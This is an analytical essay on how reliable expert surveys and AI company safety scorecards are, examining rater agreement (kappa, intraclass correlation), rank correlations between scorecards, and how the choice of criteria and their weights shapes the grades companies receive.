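Expert ratings usually don't include a score for side effects either. One respondent to the 2025 survey worried that research on forecasting capabilities, the top-ranked area, could also speed up capabilities with harmful uses. Others noted that tools for monitoring AI agents overlap with surveillance, and they wanted funders to keep such monitoring out of direct government control. These concerns appear in the written comments, but the scores don't visibly reflect them.

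The two questions in that survey also leave out the chance of success. The importance question is based on the assumption that researchers solve the problem and companies adopt the solution, and the tractability question covers only measurable progress. A respondent could therefore strongly agree that a problem is important and tractable without ever expecting anyone to solve it. These surveys also did not follow up on whether highly rated techniques turned out to work.

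A measure's value also depends on how well someone carries it out. A "third-party model audit" might mean two days with the public version of a chatbot, or three months with the model's weights and the company's internal records, and the survey does not record which one a rater imagined. Timing is also ambiguous. Schuett and colleagues did not specify when labs should adopt the 50 practices, and they acknowledge that some respondents may have read "should" as "now" while others thought of a point closer to AGI.

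Raters may not know the intervention they are rating. In the 2023 survey, 25.5 percent answered "I don't know" to the statement that labs should adopt a framework for enterprise risk management (managing risk across a whole organization). The researchers suspect that many respondents had not heard of the frameworks the survey gave as examples. The statement averaged 1.0, while a similarly phrased one about information security standards averaged 1.5. Some of that difference may reflect respondents' familiarity with the practices more than the practices' merit.

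O'Brien and colleagues reduced this problem by asking people to rate only the areas they knew. But the people who know an area best often work in it and may want it to get more funding. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers could not check whether respondents favored their own fields. They propose asking future respondents to state their specialties so that analysts can check for this bias.

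In one of the largest recent expert studies, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged how severe various risks are, who is vulnerable to them and who should deal with them. The researchers did not examine which mitigations work or what they cost, and they recommend a separate Delphi study on effectiveness and tractability.

### One measure at a time, or a package

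Respondents who rate interventions one by one can approve of them all, but companies and funders with limited money have to choose. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, from February 2026, asked 59 people who attended a meeting on existential risk where their community should put its resources. One question let them pick up to three of 14 fields that most needed significantly more resources. They most often picked advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy. Technical AI safety research came tenth, picked by 15 percent of respondents.

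That result is striking because technical research did so well when O'Brien and colleagues asked about it area by area. Respondents may still value the research, since the question was about additional resources, and someone who considers technical research valuable but already well funded would choose something else. One commenter also objected that the organizers had invited people with similar views and recommended memos that promoted some of the priorities that later did well. An organizer agreed that the effect was real but thought it was small, since attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent and many people had probably answered before reading them.

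The same respondents also rated risk categories one at a time, on a scale from "much less" to "much more" resources. The commenter guessed that some respondents wanted more for everything, while others imagined a fixed budget and took from one category to give to another. If so, two people with identical priorities could have given different answers.

Choosing several measures together also raises the question of how they interact. The 2023 survey has separate statements about testing for dangerous capabilities, which averaged 1.9, and pausing development if they turn up, which averaged 1.6. Each got a high score, but testing does little good at a company that ignores the results. Other measures overlap. Suppose that two monitoring systems each catch 80 percent of attempts to misuse a model. If their failures are unrelated, the share of attempts that gets past both is:

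0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04

If two systems each miss 20 percent of attempts, and their misses are independent, 4 percent of attempts get past both. If both systems miss exactly the same attempts, 20 percent get past both, and the second system adds nothing. A rater who looked at each system alone would have no reason to score them differently in the two cases.

The 2024 survey partly addressed this problem by asking experts for their preferred combinations of measures. The three measures with the best individual ratings were also the most popular choices, each selected by more than 40 percent of experts. This is some evidence that experts did not rate them highly just to be polite. But counting how often experts selected each measure again produces individual scores, which do not show whether the same experts wanted all three or whether they thought one was worth having only alongside another.

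A survey could not cover every possible package of 27 measures, because including or leaving out each one gives 2²⁷ combinations, or about 134 million. Researchers have to choose a few packages to ask about. MIT Sloan describes a study in which 272 experts judged risks with and without a whole package of mitigations. Their answers partly reflect how the measures work together, but a company that could afford only half the package would not learn from them which half to keep.

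## How far do raters agree when they score the same thing?

A grade or rating is of little use if another qualified rater would have given a very different one. The simplest check is to have two people score the same items independently. Of the four company scorecards described above, only the Foundation Model Transparency Index reports how often its scorers agreed.

### Agreement beyond chance

For the index's first edition, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored ten companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored each of the 1,000 combinations and agreed on 85.2 percent. That sounds high, but two people who answered at random would also agree on many of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

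κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of items that both raters scored the same. Chance agreement is the share they would score the same if each kept their own proportion of yeses but assigned them at random. The top of the fraction is the amount by which observed agreement exceeds chance agreement, and the bottom is the largest possible excess. A kappa of 1 therefore means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

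Bommasani and colleagues report a kappa of 0.67, which implies a chance agreement of about 55 percent:

(0.852 − 0.55) ÷ (1 − 0.55) ≈ 0.67

They call this "substantial" agreement, using a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. On that scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial." The labels are only conventions, and a "substantial" kappa may still be too low for ranking companies with similar scores.

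Kappa can also mislead when nearly all the answers are the same. Suppose two experts each approve 95 of 100 safety practices but reject different ones. They agree on 90 percent of the practices, but they would be expected to agree on 90.5 percent by chance, so kappa is slightly below zero. Surveys in which experts approve of almost everything would have this problem. Reporting both the agreement rate and kappa is best.

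The next edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), reports almost the same agreement rate, 85.3 percent across 1,400 decisions. This is a little surprising, because the evidence had improved. In 2023 the researchers searched the internet for evidence, and some disagreements arose because one of them had missed a document. In 2024 the companies wrote reports that addressed every indicator, which the team expected to make scoring less subjective. Some of the companies were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many disagreements were about how to interpret an indicator.

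In 2025, when Wan and colleagues replaced or rewrote most of the indicators, agreement rose to 89.4 percent of 1,300 decisions. Some of the new definitions left less to interpretation. For example, a company had to have released the code and prompts to claim that outsiders could reproduce its tests. Part of the rise could be due to a larger number of obvious noes, since the average score was only about 31 before companies responded. But if each scorer said yes 31 percent of the time, they would agree by chance on about 57 percent of decisions, and kappa would be about 0.75, so agreement probably improved even after allowing for chance.

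In all three editions, the scorers belonged to the team that ran the index. People who have discussed a definition for months share an understanding of it that outsiders lack, so two outsiders would probably agree less often. The 2024 paper suggests using scorers from outside the research team.

### Sixteen companies and their promises to the White House

Raters had a harder task in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the US government, including to test models for dangerous capabilities, protect model weights and mark AI-generated images. Apple joined them in 2024. The study divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording, and counted only what the companies had published about their own conduct by the end of 2024.

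Two of the paper's authors independently scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 company-indicator pairs, or 75.6 percent, which the paper describes as "substantial agreement."

That description is too generous if "substantial" has the meaning it has on Landis and Koch's scale. The paper gives no kappa in its account of the scoring, but its average final score of 52.3 percent allows an estimate. If both scorers said yes about 52 percent of the time, they would both say yes by chance on about 27 percent of pairs and both say no on about 23 percent:

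chance agreement = 0.523 × 0.523 + 0.477 × 0.477 ≈ 0.50

κ = (0.756 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.51

A kappa of 0.51 counts as moderate agreement. The estimate assumes that each scorer's initial share of yeses matched the average share in the final scores, which the team reached only after settling disagreements. The result doesn't depend heavily on this assumption, since kappa would still be about 0.46 if both scorers had said yes 65 percent of the time.

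Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording and to differences in how detailed the companies' documents were. For example, the companies promised to work on "protecting children," which could mean stopping a model from generating sexual images of children or monitoring how young children use a chatbot. The team gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta therefore got the point for its partnerships with two child-protection organizations, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Another careful scorer could have weighed the encryption against the partnerships and denied the point.

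The 117 disagreements work out to about 7.3 per company. If each was equally likely to favor either scorer, the two scorers' totals for a company would typically differ by about √7.3 ≈ 2.7 indicators, or 9 points on a 100-point scale. The difference would be larger if one scorer was consistently stricter. An error of this size matters for comparing IBM and Nvidia, which were only 3 points apart, but hardly matters for comparing OpenAI, at 83 percent, with Apple, at 13 percent. For the 2025 transparency index, the same calculation gives a smaller typical difference, about 3 points, because there were more indicators and the scorers disagreed on a smaller share of them.

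### What yes-or-no questions gain and lose

Yes-or-no questions raise the agreement rate partly because they give raters fewer ways to differ. In an invented example, two raters score four companies on SaferAI's seven-point scale, which runs from 0 to 100 percent:

| | Company 1 | Company 2 | Company 3 | Company 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 0 | 25 | 75 | 90 |
| Rater B | 10 | 50 | 90 | 75 |

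The raters never give the same score, so their agreement rate is zero. If they only have to say whether each company scores above 50 percent, both answer no, no, yes, yes, and their agreement rate is 100 percent, even though neither has changed their mind about any company. Chance agreement also rises when there are fewer options. Two people who guess evenly among seven scores will match about 14 percent of the time, while two who guess evenly between yes and no will match half the time.

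Breaking a broad promise into narrow questions also helps because, as Wang and colleagues argue, it leaves less room for subjective judgment. Two people can more easily agree on whether a company pays outsiders for finding flaws in its AI systems than on whether its security is good. It helps less when the question stays vague, as it did with protecting children.

Yes-or-no scoring loses detail. In the example, Rater A thinks that Company 2 has made a start and Company 1 has done nothing, but both companies get a no. A yes can also mean very little. Fourteen of the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments got full marks for watermarking and related measures, in many cases because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. Two scorers could agree perfectly on those marks, but the marks would not show how well the companies protect the public.

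### Letter grades and other graded scales

On a graded scale, ordinary kappa counts a B and a C as the same disagreement as an A and an F. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for close scores, but its value depends on how much credit they get. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored the feasibility of seven mechanisms for governing AI on a four-point scale. They gave the same score to five and differed by one point on the other two. Kappa was 0.53 with no credit for close scores, 0.63 with some and 0.74 with more.

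The same ratings therefore count as "moderate" or "substantial" depending on the formula. The researchers chose the version that gives the highest kappa before comparing any ratings, so they did not pick it to make the result look better, and they reported all three. They also calculated that agreement on one more mechanism would have raised the kappa of 0.74 to 0.87. With only seven items, saying that the raters matched on five and nearly matched on two is more informative than any of the kappas.

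For graded scores from several raters, researchers often use the intraclass correlation. It is the share of all the variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the things being rated:

intraclass correlation = variance between the things rated ÷ total variance of the ratings

The rest comes from differences between raters and from random error. A value of 1 means the raters agreed on every item's score, and a value near 0 means the score depends almost entirely on who gave it.

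*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.269 for three experts who rated AI responses about mental health, meaning that only about 27 percent of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the responses. Agreement was lowest, at 0.087, on whether a response kept proper boundaries and included ethical disclaimers, which is the kind of question a safety rater would care about. Averaging the three experts' ratings raised the reliability on that question to only 0.223.

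When one of these experts gave a high score, the others tended to give low ones. They did so because they held different views about what an AI system should do for a person in distress, not just because they were careless. Averaging such scores can give a middling value that none of the experts would defend. The same pattern could appear when experts grade a company's research if they disagree about whether interpretability research is a sound safety strategy.

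### How discussion and averaging hide disagreement

In the transparency index and the White House study, scorers settled their disagreements by discussion. This works well when one scorer has overlooked a document, since the other can point to it. When the wording is ambiguous, discussion produces a decision, but another team could discuss the same evidence and decide the opposite. In the final White House scores, a yes that both scorers gave at once counts the same as one that the team argued over. Disagreement is also not visible in SaferAI's published ratings, because Stelling and colleagues revised their scores before publishing them.

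*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of European research grants, cites earlier work which found that panel discussion reduced disagreement between individual raters but did not make the final score more reliable. Discussion brings the scores of one panel's members closer together, but a second panel may agree on a different score.

More raters do not help readers judge reliability if readers see only the combined result. Just before its 2023 AI Safety Summit, the UK government published 42 recommended safety practices for AI companies. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, a Cambridge-hosted article by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, describes how 15 researchers compared six companies' policies with that list. A company earned 2 points for each practice it met, 1 for each it "maybe" met and 0 for each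 it did not meet, for a maximum of 84. At least two people independently assigned and checked every score.

The totals ranged from 48 percent for Meta to 82 percent for Anthropic. Google DeepMind and Microsoft each scored 75 percent, OpenAI scored 74 percent and Amazon scored 58 percent. The article doesn't report how often the scorers agreed or how far apart their scores were, but it links to a spreadsheet where readers can try other scores.

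Small disagreements could have changed the results. OpenAI was one point out of 84 behind the two companies just above it. Anthropic got a B, which required 80 percent, and would have dropped to a C if it had lost two points. The middle score makes such shifts likely, because "maybe meets best practice" could mean either that a policy was half-finished or that the scorer was unsure. The team also noticed that every company met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, and suspected that its wording was too broad. An item like that raises agreement without helping to distinguish the companies.

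For the *AI Safety Index*, agreement between raters is unknown because the Future of Life Institute publishes only average grades. The institute acknowledges that panelists' backgrounds shape their judgments, and that letting them weight the indicators as they like can make their grades less consistent. The published comments give a few hints about agreement, but not enough to tell how far apart the grades were. On risk assessment, for example, two reviewers singled out OpenAI for its breadth, while one praised Anthropic's tests for scheming and for models' ability to do AI research.

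The averages limit how much the reviewers could have disagreed about the lowest-scoring companies. Grades cannot go below 0, so with Mistral's overall score of 0.33, As could have made up only about 8 percent of the weighted total, even if every grade that was not an F had been an A. The reviewers must have largely agreed that Mistral did badly. Anthropic's 2.66 allows far more disagreement. The institute could publish the range of grades in each domain without naming the reviewers, and readers would then know how much confidence to place in the order of the leading companies.

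### How reviewers of papers and grants compare

Scientists have studied agreement between expert reviewers for much longer, and their results give a sense of what to expect. In 2014, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent 170 submitted papers to two separate committees. *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment* gives the decisions on the 166 papers that completed the process:

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
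|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees agreed on 123 papers, or 74 percent. Most of those were rejections, and about half the papers that one committee accepted were ones the other rejected. Since each committee accepted only about 26 percent of the papers, they would have agreed on 61 percent by chance:

κ = (0.741 − 0.613) ÷ (1 − 0.613) ≈ 0.33

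The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23 percent of them, and that about half the accepted papers would change if the process were run again. The committees would have disagreed on about 35 percent by chance alone, which gives a kappa of 0.34.

The 77 percent agreement at NeurIPS in 2021 was slightly higher than the 75.6 percent in the White House study, but its kappa was much lower:

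| Exercise | Decisions | Agreement rate | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency index, 2023 | 1,000 | 85.2% | about 55% | 0.67 |
| Transparency index, 2024 | 1,400 | 85.3% | about 51% | about 0.70 |
| Transparency index, 2025 | 1,300 | 89.4% | about 57% | about 0.75 |
| White House commitments | 480 | 75.6% | about 50% | about 0.51 |
| NeurIPS, 2014 | 166 | 74.1% | 61% | 0.33 |
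| NeurIPS, 2021 | 882 | 77.0% | 65% | 0.34 |

The kappas for the 2024 and 2025 transparency indexes and the White House study are estimates from average scores, assuming that both scorers said yes equally often.

The scorers in the transparency index and the White House study mostly had to find out whether a company had published something, so their agreement doesn't show that AI scorecards are generally more reliable than peer review. A conference committee has to judge how good a paper is, which is closer to what a reviewer for the *AI Safety Index* does when grading a company's safety strategy, or what an expert does when rating a line of research.

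Grant reviewers, much like experts who rate safety research, judge work that nobody has done yet. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites intraclass correlations of 0.18 to 0.37 for nine programs at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund. However, the Marie Curie study found very high agreement among its reviewers, even before they met to discuss the proposals. The study suggests that this may be partly because the proposals were generally strong.

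Reviewers may find it easier to agree on what is bad than on what is excellent. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81 to 82 percent of the weaker applications but only 33 to 35 percent of the top-scoring ones. This is partly because the fundable range was narrow, so a small difference in scores could push an application out of it. The reviewers' scores were further apart for the weaker applications, though. If AI safety experts behave similarly, a panel's verdict that a company fails will be more dependable than its choice of the best one.

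It is also hard to predict which reviewers will disagree. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analyzed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian research funders. They examined factors such as reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other, and found mostly small effects.

Some disagreement is useful. *Registered report protocol*, a plan for a study of grant reviewers, points out that no reviewer has a complete overview of a field and that different experts notice different things. The *AI Safety Index* panel includes specialists in machine learning and governance. If the machine-learning specialists expected a company's safety plan to fail for technical reasons while the governance specialists admired its oversight rules, a reader would learn more from those two opinions than from an average score.

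## Do different scorecards rank the same companies alike?

Two scorecards can rank the same companies differently even when the raters within each agree closely. Stelling and colleagues, who score safety frameworks for SaferAI, gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. They point out that AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, and that the *AI Safety Index* also scored Google DeepMind higher. In the index's December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute's panel gave Google DeepMind a C (2.08) and Meta a D (1.10).

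### Why Meta beat Google DeepMind on one scorecard

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scoring only the written framework, while the other two scorecards also count things like safety research and model cards. Meta's framework describes more fully how the company models threats and how it will monitor a model after release. Google DeepMind's leaves more to the company's discretion, with phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary."

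The category scores from AI Lab Watch support this explanation. In July 2025, Google DeepMind led Meta there by 16 points, 21 percent to 5. Most of that lead came from two categories:

risk assessment: 0.27 × (29 − 1) ≈ 7.6 points

safety research: 0.14 × (56 − 28) ≈ 3.9 points

Together they account for about 11.5 of the 16 points. A company earns those points mainly by testing its models and publishing research, but SaferAI gives credit for either only if the framework commits the company to it.

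A difference in subject matter can't explain why the *AI Safety Index*'s panel disagreed with SaferAI about safety frameworks, because both judged the same frameworks under the same headings. One of the index's six domains covers only safety frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute built it on SaferAI's indicators but left the grading to its panel. In that domain, the panel gave Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Meta a D+.

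SaferAI's one-point gap is also too small to mean much. Meta led on three of the four parts of the rating, but Google DeepMind led by 27 percent to 20 on risk treatment, the part about reducing risks. The order on governance changed between rounds. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), a July evidence sheet with SaferAI's scores, showed Google DeepMind ahead of Meta by 16 percent to 15. In the later paper, Google DeepMind trailed by 12 to 15. SaferAI found the two frameworks about equally weak, while the other graders thought Google DeepMind was clearly better.

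### Five companies on four scorecards

Twenty companies appear on at least one of four scorecards from 2025, but only five appear on all of them. The table gives their scores, with each company's rank among the five in parentheses:

| Company | Stelling and colleagues (frameworks) | Future of Life Institute (December 2025) | Wan and colleagues (transparency) | AI Lab Watch (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
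| Anthropic | 34% (1) | 2.67 (1) | 46 (1) | 27% (1) |
| OpenAI | 33% (2) | 2.31 (2) | 35 (3) | 17% (3) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% (4) | 2.08 (3) | 41 (2) | 21% (2) |
| Meta | 21% (3) | 1.10 (5) | 31 (4) | 5% (4) |
| xAI | 16% (5) | 1.17 (4) | 14 (5) | 3% (5) |

UC Berkeley assessed four of these companies, all but xAI, in April 2026. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Berkeley found "varying levels of alignment" with recommended practices, but this finding does not rank the companies.

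Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orders are. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. When there are no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − (6 × Σd²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of companies, d is the difference between a company's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. Between SaferAI's ranking and the *AI Safety Index*, the difference is 0 for Anthropic and OpenAI, 1 for Google DeepMind, 2 for Meta and 1 for xAI:

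Σd² = 0 + 0 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 6

ρ = 1 − (6 × 6) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.70

The same calculation for every pair gives:

| Pair of scorecards | Σd² | Rank correlation | Random orders that would agree at least this well |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI and *AI Safety Index* | 6 | 0.70 | 14 in 120 |
| SaferAI and transparency index | 6 | 0.70 | 14 in 120 |
| SaferAI and AI Lab Watch | 6 | 0.70 | 14 in 120 |
| *AI Safety Index* and transparency index | 4 | 0.80 | 8 in 120 |
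| *AI Safety Index* and AI Lab Watch | 4 | 0.80 | 8 in 120 |
| Transparency index and AI Lab Watch | 0 | 1.00 | 1 in 120 |

These correlations look high, but they are weak evidence because they cover only five companies. Of the 120 ways to order five companies, 14 would give a correlation of 0.70 or more by chance. Small changes in score can also change the correlation considerably. If Meta and Google DeepMind, which are one point apart in SaferAI's ranking, had swapped places there, its correlation with the *AI Safety Index* would have been 0.90. If Meta and xAI, which are 0.07 apart in the index, had also swapped places there, the correlation would have been 1.00.

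The *AI Safety Index* and the transparency index also cover DeepSeek and Alibaba. With seven companies, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.71. Random orders would produce a correlation at least this high about 4 percent of the time, so the two scorecards probably agree to some extent. They differ most on xAI, which ranks fourth of the seven in the *AI Safety Index* and last in the transparency index.

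The rankings may differ partly because companies chose to help different graders. In 2025, xAI returned the Future of Life Institute's survey but sent no report to Wan and colleagues, while Meta sent the report but did not return the survey. Each company ranked ahead of the other on the scorecard it had cooperated with. In 2026, Meta returned the institute's survey and xAI did not, and Meta moved ahead of xAI on that scorecard, though Meta's framework had also changed by then. Cooperation isn't the only factor, since Anthropic had the highest transparency score of the five companies without sending a report.

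Scorecards can also rank companies differently because they were made at different times. Six companies have been in the transparency index since 2023, and Bommasani and colleagues report that Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places among them to the bottom two. The rank correlation for the six between the 2023 and 2025 editions is −0.66. Both the companies' disclosures and the index's indicators changed between those editions. A low correlation between two scorecards made years apart would therefore be weak evidence that their makers disagree.

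All four scorecards from 2025 rank Anthropic first among the five companies and OpenAI ahead of both Meta and xAI. They split evenly on whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind comes second. The agreement about Anthropic is weaker evidence than four independent verdicts would be, because the scorecards share material and an error in it could affect more than one of them. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators, and its grades on existential safety also draw on AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. For the July 2026 edition, SaferAI also gave the Future of Life Institute the evidence behind SaferAI's own ratings.

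### The same problem in ESG ratings

A company that one agency rates highly on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance may get a poor rating from another. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six ESG rating agencies in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022) and found that the correlation between two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54.

The six correlations between AI scorecards average 0.78, but this doesn't show that they are more reliable than ESG ratings. The ESG study compared hundreds of companies, many of them similar to each other. Some of the five AI companies publish a lot about safety and others publish very little, and almost any reasonable method would separate these two groups.

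Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon divided the disagreement into three parts. Scope is the difference in what the agencies rate. For example, one might include a company's lobbying while another ignores it. Measurement is the difference in how they rate the same thing, as when one agency judges labor practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits from workers. Weight is the difference in how much each item counts toward the total.

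To separate the three sources of disagreement, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 common categories and estimated the weight each agency gave to each category. Measurement accounted for 56 percent of the disagreement between ratings, scope for 38 percent and weight for 6 percent.

Differences in weight explain only a small share of the disagreement, so the agencies would still have disagreed if they had all used the same weights. The large share explained by differences in measurement is more troubling for users of the ratings. An investor who cares only about labor practices can ignore an agency's lobbying scores, but will still find that two agencies rate the same company's labor practices differently.

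### Scope, measurement and weight in AI scorecards

Nobody can calculate reliable shares like these for AI scorecards, because there are too few companies and the *AI Safety Index* has no separate scores for its indicators. But all three sources of disagreement are visible in the scorecards.

Google probably ranks ahead of OpenAI on transparency because the transparency index and SaferAI's ratings cover different topics. Wan and colleagues give Google more credit than OpenAI for disclosing how it acquires training data, which SaferAI does not rate. On the index's ten indicators for risks and ways to reduce them, OpenAI and Anthropic each earned seven points, Google three, Meta one and xAI none. Ranking the companies on these ten indicators alone would raise the correlation with SaferAI's ranking from 0.70 to 0.87. (The correlation is calculated from the ranks, and tied companies share the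 average of their ranks.) This evidence is only suggestive, since another choice of indicators could have given a different result.

The best evidence that SaferAI and the *AI Safety Index* disagree over measurement comes from the safety frameworks. The correlation between their ratings is 0.70 for the whole index but 0.58 for its frameworks domain. The domain's letter grades contain many ties, and with five companies the drop could easily be chance. Still, if a difference in scope were the main reason they disagree, the correlation should have been higher when both rated only the frameworks.

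Some of that disagreement may be about how much each part of a framework should count. SaferAI fixes these weights in advance, while the institute leaves them to its reviewers. If risk treatment had counted for 40 percent of SaferAI's rating, with the rest split evenly among the other three parts, Google DeepMind would have scored about 22 percent and Meta 21. A reviewer who cares most about how companies reduce risks could accept all of SaferAI's scores for the four parts and still prefer Google DeepMind's framework. Since the reviewers' weights are unknown, they could disagree with SaferAI about how to read the frameworks or about which parts matter.

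### Do the scorecards complement one another?

Stelling and colleagues argue that the different rankings "complement rather than contradict each other" because they measure different dimensions of safety practice. This is a good defense of the individual scores. Readers can use SaferAI's rating to see whether Meta has made clear promises, and AI Lab Watch's to see how much research it has published. Meta can score higher on promises than on research without the two scorecards contradicting each other.

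The argument does not explain why two scorecards rate the same thing differently, as SaferAI and the *AI Safety Index* do for safety frameworks. It could also excuse almost any disagreement, because people can always find some difference between two scorecards afterward. It is more convincing when supported by specific differences, such as those Stelling and colleagues point out in the wording of the two companies' frameworks. It would be stronger still if scorecard makers predicted, before seeing the results, which companies would do better under their method.

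Some scorecards also reward opposite behavior. Wan and colleagues give a company a point for releasing its model's weights to the public. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute advised Meta to take "a more cautious stance" toward releasing them. Both positions are reasonable, since open weights let outsiders study a model but also let them remove its safeguards. But a company can't satisfy both graders on this point, and averaging the two scores doesn't settle whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

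The reply does not justify a general label such as "safest company." If the scorecards measure different things, none of them measures safety as a whole, and anyone who wants to name an overall winner has to decide how much each thing matters.

Anthropic has the best claim to the label among the five companies because it would come first under any weighting of the four overall scores. However, it leads only four competitors, on scorecards that rely heavily on published information. The comparison leaves out IBM, which scored 95 for transparency against Anthropic's 46 but which the other three scorecards do not grade. In July 2026, the panel also ranked OpenAI, which is in second place overall, first for risk assessment, so a customer who cares most about how thoroughly a company tests its models would have reason to prefer OpenAI.

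## How much do the choice of criteria and their weights decide the result?

A scorecard gives zero weight to anything it leaves out, so choosing what to rate is part of setting the weights. That choice can change between editions. The first edition of the *AI Safety Index*, in 2024, had 42 indicators, according to the Future of Life Institute. The July 2026 edition has 37, including two new ones, one on companies' work for the military and one on major safety incidents and how companies responded to them.

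The two new indicators let reviewers count harms that safety benchmarks miss. The Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements," including a reported link to a strike on a school in Iran, and cited lawsuits against OpenAI and Google DeepMind over suicides. Both indicators belong to the current-harms domain, which still counts for a sixth of the total. That domain now has nine indicators instead of seven, so the older ones, such as user privacy, probably count for a little less.

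Some harms still have no indicator, which favors companies whose worst effects are hard to measure. The institute lists environmental costs, concentration of power and effects on education among the harms it finds hard to quantify or attribute to one company. One reviewer called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm."

A criterion can also change every company's grade without changing their order. The institute says that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address existential risk strategy, which it included because prominent researchers consider it urgent. Without the existential safety domain, where Anthropic has a D+ (1.3), Anthropic's overall score would be about:

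(6 × 2.66 − 1.3) ÷ 5 ≈ 2.9

That is a B- instead of a C+. OpenAI would rise from a C to a C+, and the first four companies would stay in the same order. Someone who rejects the institute's concern about existential risk therefore has reason to dispute how low the grades are, but not which company leads.

### The institute's own survey and statement

Two of the ten indicators for information sharing concern the institute's own projects. They record whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks) until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable.

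The index describes the statement as an open letter backed by a broad coalition. The indicator's definition does not mention that the institute launched the letter. Hardin (2026) announced the launch on the institute's website in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also identified the institute as the organizer, and the Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* refers to "our Statement on Superintelligence".

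When an advocacy group grades companies on whether they support its campaign, the grade partly measures agreement with the group. Two more indicators in the domain raise a milder version of this problem, covering whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and how the company engages with AI safety legislation. The institute campaigns for regulation and, as Axios noted, has long advocated aggressive action against such risks. If reviewers gave all ten indicators in the domain equal weight, these four would make up about 7 percent of the overall score, and the survey and the statement alone about 3 percent.

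That is too little to explain who leads. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all returned the survey, and none of their corporate leaders signed the statement, although a few employees at each company did. Further down, it could matter. Z.ai returned the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba Cloud did neither. With equal weights, an A (4.0) instead of an F (0) on both indicators would add:

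(2 × 4.0) ÷ 10 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.13

Z.ai finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud. Both got a D for information sharing, so the actual effect was probably smaller than 0.13, or Alibaba Cloud made up for it on other indicators. But an effect of just 0.013 would have been enough to decide their order.

The Future of Life Institute argues that the domains in its scorecard reflect the principles in the European Union's code of practice for AI and the G7's reporting process for AI developers. It says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. The reviewers, not the institute's staff, assign the grades, and they can ignore any indicator they consider irrelevant. The institute calls the result "impartial" and presents it as a way to counter competitive pressures that may reward profits over safety.

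This is a good defense of the survey indicator. The institute publishes the answers, and some are informative. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. The defense of the statement indicator is weaker, because a company can oppose a ban on superintelligence and still be careful. Z.ai is the only company whose chief executive signed the statement, yet it got an F for existential safety, and reviewers described its strategy of deferring to the government as "complete passivity." A signature is evidently a poor guide to practice, and the F also suggests that the panel doesn't simply reward agreement with the institute.

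The institute selected the panel, though the panel may be independent of the companies. One member, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, signed the statement. Another, David Krueger, is quoted on the index's Future of Life Institute page calling the companies' lack of progress toward credible safety plans "scandalous." A panel with other views might have given the statement no weight, although these members may well be right, and experts without opinions would be hard to find. Publishing grades with and without the statement would show how much it matters, but reviewers grade whole domains, so the institute can't simply subtract the statement's effect.

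### New indicators and a 17-point fall

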